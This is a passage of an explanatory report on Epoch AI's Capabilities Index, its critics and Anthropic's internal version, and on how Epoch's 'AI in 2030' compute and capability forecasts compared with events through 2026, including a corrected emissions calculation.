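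The test also changes over time. Its creators rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025 and have changed about 10% since. Another 10% of tasks depend on live websites. If corrections make tasks easier, newer models will appear to have improved more than they have.

OSWorld is now close to saturation. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%, near the ceiling that a 10% error rate would suggest. OSWorld's creators have made a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

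### Objections to a single scale

A single score hides differences in models' strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a researcher used principal component analysis, which looks for the few underlying patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of scores. The largest pattern, general capability, explained about half of the variation. The second was borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized this profile as Claude's, so the pattern was named "Claudiness".

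Epoch AI replies that a single number is still a good approximation. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. These correlations are high enough to justify using the index for broad trends, but the relevant benchmarks are a better guide for choosing a model for a particular job.

The correlation doesn't show why models improve at everything together. One underlying ability may help with every task, or developers may be paying to improve each skill separately because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, a rising index would be little evidence of progress on tasks that developers haven't worked on. Epoch's researcher treats Claudiness as slight evidence for this explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

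Developers may also tune their models for well-known benchmarks. Epoch tested this by comparing benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test used only 19 benchmarks, and publishing a score is an imperfect sign of tuning. Epoch also found that most developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, closely match its own runs. This suggests that most developers report their scores honestly, but it doesn't rule out tuning, because a model tuned for GPQA would do well in Epoch's runs too. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far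 these models trail closed ones.

A more technical problem is that the index depends on how creators divide their questions into benchmarks. If they split one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, its weight doubles even though no model has answered a new question. Epoch acknowledges this flaw, which comes from using each benchmark's average score. Fitting the answers to individual questions would fix it, but many benchmarks don't publish them. The overall trend seems fairly insensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Epoch refitted its statistical model 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of benchmarks, the annual gain stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Individual scores depend more on which benchmarks are included, especially for a model with only the minimum of four.

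The index has risen in nearly straight lines while time horizons have grown exponentially. These trends are consistent because each fixed gain on the index multiplies the time horizon by a fixed amount. A ten-point gain corresponds to roughly two doublings, such as from 4 minutes to 16 minutes or from 4 hours to 16 hours.

This doesn't settle which chart better represents "true" capability. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch assumed. Epoch also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well, so the data can't establish the exact spacing between models. The index is better at showing which models are ahead and whether the pace of progress has changed a lot than at showing that progress is linear.

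### How Epoch and Anthropic used the index in 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 update found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Extending the trend to 3 December 2026 gives a score of 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* gives the current best score as 173, so progress has been somewhat faster than the central projection but within the interval. The GPT-5 model ranked first of 136 when it came out and now ranks 71st of 242.

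Epoch has also added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly address the objection about specialization. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out. Epoch found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on the cybersecurity index and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

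Anthropic has built its own version of the index to watch for acceleration in AI capabilities. This version first appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. A day later Anthropic (2026) changed the wording to distinguish its "internal fork" from Epoch's public leaderboard. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's numbers aren't comparable with Epoch's.

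Anthropic splits its trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that the ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company made the split. That wide range is a reason for caution, as is the false-alarm rate of Epoch's similar test. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to research by humans rather than by AI.

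METR used Anthropic's version of the index in its November 2026 assessment, which estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's calculation as they can Epoch's. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on scores that a statistical consultant had to read off a chart.

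## The AI in 2030 forecast and how it has fared

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends trends in compute and capability to the end of the decade. It argues that more compute is the main cause of AI progress, that compute can keep growing until 2030, and that once models start to improve on a benchmark, further scaling will keep raising their scores.

A long record supports putting compute first. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. Models with more training compute also tend to score higher on benchmarks. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compute accounts for about 45% of the variation between models, which is a large share for a single input, and data, methods and other factors account for the rest.

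Epoch AI accepts that better algorithms also contribute to AI progress, but argues that the most valuable ones let developers make good use of more compute, and that researchers may need compute to find them. In reasoning models, for example, reinforcement learning made it worthwhile to use far more compute on each answer, and using more compute for the reinforcement learning itself improved the models further. Epoch still called this a key uncertainty, because capabilities could improve faster than it forecast if compute turned out not to be the bottleneck.

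Five years of fourfold growth multiply compute by 4⁵ = 1,024. That takes the largest training run from about 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²⁹, which would have kept the largest cluster of 2020 busy for more than 3,000 years. Epoch extended the related trends in the same way:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 2030 on trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5x | about 10²⁹ FLOP |
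| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9x | about $200 billion |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1x | about 10 GW |
| AI chips installed worldwide | 2.3x | 600 million H100-equivalents |
| Revenue of a leading AI company | 2–3x | hundreds of billions of dollars |

The $200 billion is the price of a cluster that could train many models. Epoch expected the compute for one model to cost billions, although its own figure for cost growth, 2.5x a year from a start of hundreds of millions, implies tens of billions.

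### Four possible obstacles

Epoch considered investment the largest uncertainty. Its main reason for optimism was that revenue, if it kept tripling every year, would grow large enough to pay for the clusters. Epoch also modeled the potential value of automating tasks that people can do remotely, which make up about a third of work tasks in the United States. In the model, doubling output in a tenth of those tasks would raise GDP by 1–2%, and doubling it in half of them would raise GDP by 6–10%, but the model gives no timeline for these gains. Epoch's precedent is the web, where online sales took about a decade to match the IT investments of 1999. This shows that returns can come long after the spending, but many of those early investors lost their money in the crash of 2000.

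Companies might also move compute from training to inference. Epoch replied that balancing the two takes less compute overall. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If a tenfold increase in training compute lets the model do equally well with a tenth of the inference compute, the company can use 10 units for each and get the same results with 20 units instead of 101.

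Data looked likely to become a limit sooner. Training datasets for language models had grown 2.7x a year, and developers could use up all public human-written text by about 2027. Images, video and audio might enlarge the supply tenfold. Models can also generate their own training data, especially in subjects where a computer can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its reasoning model R1. Epoch concluded that human-written text would probably run short but that this wouldn't stop compute from growing.

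The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch answered that a leading run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips, which left room to expand. But if runs grow fourfold a year through bigger clusters alone, a leading run's share reaches about 40% after five years, and at fivefold growth it passes 100%. Even if everything goes well, single runs can't keep growing that fast for long after 2030.

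A 10 GW training run would need more electricity than all but the largest power plants generate. Developers can spread a run over several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, and they can fairly quickly build off-grid gas plants or solar farms with batteries. Epoch AI thought that power was unlikely to hold back scaling before 2028 and that the industry could probably solve the problem after that.

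The projections for power and compute are hard to reconcile, however. With the GB200 chips from the earlier worked example, 10 GW would power the equivalent of about 9.3 million H100s. At 30% utilization, they would take about 14 months to do 10²⁹ FLOP, whereas Epoch noted reports that leading runs had settled at around two months. Chips will have to do about seven times as much computing per watt, or the runs will have to take longer or use more power.

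Epoch researchers Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that compute growth would probably slow. Bigger clusters take longer to plan and build, so investors have to commit more money before they know whether the last round of scaling paid off. Uncertain investors will tend to expand in smaller steps. Epoch's data center work gives this argument some support, since the gigawatt sites it tracked took up to 3.6 years to build. The 2030 forecast is better supported for its first few years, because the spending plans Epoch relied on ran only to 2028.

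### An error in the electricity estimate

Epoch also estimated the carbon emissions from AI's use of electricity, and here it made a mistake. It started from 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, assumed that consumption would double every year, and arrived at 640 TWh in 2030. It then applied the average for the world's power grids, 400 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour:

640 billion kWh × 0.4 kg = 256 million tonnes

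Epoch gave the result as 124 million tonnes. That figure matches its separate, lower projection, in which AI uses 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, so Epoch probably mixed up two versions of the calculation. The 640 TWh figure is also wrong, because there are seven doublings between 2023 and 2030, not six. The correct figure is 1,280 TWh.

| AI electricity use in 2030 | Share of world demand | CO₂ at 400 g per kWh | Share of world emissions |
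| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 310 TWh (Epoch's lower projection) | 1.2% | 124 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| 640 TWh (Epoch's stated figure) | 2.4% | 256 million tonnes | 0.7% |
| 1,280 TWh (seven doublings) | 4.9% | 512 million tonnes | 1.3% |

Epoch's headline range of 0.03% to 0.3% of world emissions therefore holds only for the lower projection. Its comparison with commercial flights, at 2.5%, holds in every row, but its statement that AI would emit less than the world's data centers did in 2025 (about 180 million tonnes) does not.

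### How Epoch forecast capabilities

For each scientific field, Epoch picked relevant benchmarks and kept only the scores of models that were plausibly the best when they came out. It rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1, then fitted a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that the index uses, against time:

score = σ(k(t − t₀))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score passes 50%, and k sets how fast the score rises. Epoch drew a 90% prediction band around each curve. The band is based on how far past scores were from the curve, so it doesn't account for a change in the trend. Epoch warned that the real uncertainty was larger.

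Compute doesn't appear in this formula. The capability forecasts depend on the compute projections only through the assumption that both trends will continue. So if a benchmark forecast comes true, that doesn't show that compute was the cause.

| Benchmark | Task | When Epoch expected models to solve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 2026 |
| RE-Bench | Research engineering tasks of about eight hours | 2027 |
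| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | As early as 2027 |
| PoseBusters | Predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein | Within a few years |
| ProtocolQA | Open-ended questions about laboratory procedures | By 2030 |

Epoch expected that by 2030 AI would fix bugs, add features and write complex scientific programs from a plain description. In mathematics, it expected assistants that could fill in a sketched proof and translate it into a form a computer can check. Epoch called it "plausible" that AI would prove substantial results by itself before 2030 but gave no date, because no benchmark measured that ability.

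Epoch was more cautious about biology, where laboratory experiments and clinical trials take time. A new drug typically needs eight years to get through trials and approval, so most drugs that will be approved in 2030 were already in trials when Epoch wrote. AI could speed up the choice of drug targets and candidate molecules much sooner. In weather prediction, AI already beat conventional methods by 10–30% on key variables such as temperature and wind. Epoch expected the next gains to come in predicting rare events such as hurricanes, if forecasters could collect better data.

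Across all these fields, Epoch expected AI to raise productivity in desk work by at least 10–20%. It took the figure from trials in which programmers used the coding assistant Copilot. The figure may not hold as a minimum, because one of the seven studies Epoch cited, which Epoch thought might be the most rigorous, found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%. The other six found gains of 20–70%.

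Epoch declined to predict when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task. Benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and nobody knows how much compute those tasks would take. Epoch also didn't examine the risks, beyond noting that the same abilities could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that autonomous agents would add to the danger.

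### The forecasts against the events of 2026

Models improved at mathematics faster than Epoch forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so models had nearly solved the benchmark before the earliest date Epoch gave.

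Epoch still did better than most. Todd was more optimistic than most of his fellow forecasters, but he predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and didn't expect 97% until 2030. He explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of an S-curve, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to nearly 20%. Epoch's curve-fitting avoided this mistake.

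Scores on SWE-bench Verified needed to rise from about 70% in mid-2025 for Epoch's 2026 date to be right. Results on other programming tests suggest that the date was realistic and perhaps late. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

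Progress on unsolved mathematics was the biggest surprise. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. Epoch's report was bolder, calling it "plausible" before 2030. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

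In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Epoch had expected mathematicians to supply the main ideas while AI handled the routine work, and this proof went well beyond that. Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But the proof doesn't quite meet Epoch's description of AI proving results by itself, because Alpöge guided the approach.

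Revenue is also ahead of schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd, and Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September. If the combined figure only triples over the following year, it will reach $300 billion in mid-2027, about three years earlier than Epoch's projection requires. This strengthens the case that companies can pay for the clusters, but it doesn't establish that the investment will be profitable, because compute still takes more than half of Anthropic's revenue.

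The forecast is weakest in connecting benchmarks to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to compare the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length implied by their scores on Epoch's index. The index implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. Imprecise conversion between index scores and time horizons may explain some of this gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Todd also finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Epoch had warned that adoption would lag behind capability, and no forecast of AI's economic effects can yet be shown to have held up as well as Epoch's forecasts of what AI can do.

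### Was compute the cause?

Capabilities have met or beaten Epoch's forecasts, but training compute may not have grown as expected. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, fourfold annual growth would put the largest runs above 5 × 10²⁶ by late 2026. GPT-6 may well have reached that, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶.

Pretraining loss, where lower is better, provides another test. As Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in six months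 of 2026 than in the three years before.

The slow period fits poorly with a simple version of the compute-first view. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch can correctly reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use compute, but the gain came from finding a better use for compute, and extrapolating total FLOP would not have predicted it.

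More compute alone can't explain such a steep drop in 2026 if pretraining compute had been growing steadily. Suppose loss falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, and OpenAI had been increasing its pretraining compute fourfold a year. For loss to fall seven times as fast, compute would have to grow by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, each year.

OpenAI's pretraining probably hadn't been growing steadily, though. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could also use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. This explains the timing well. On this account, both compute and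 better methods contributed, but the loss figures can't show how much each did.

Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact in the figures, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, which could distort comparisons with older models. This could have hidden some earlier progress, but a change in 2024 wouldn't by itself produce a sudden drop in 2026.

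A weaker version of Epoch's premise fits all this better. Companies use most of their R&D compute for experiments, which is how they find better methods, so a company's total compute may be a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest training run. If so, the slowdown Edelman and Ho expect would hold back capabilities less if it affected only the largest runs than if it also left researchers short of compute for experiments.
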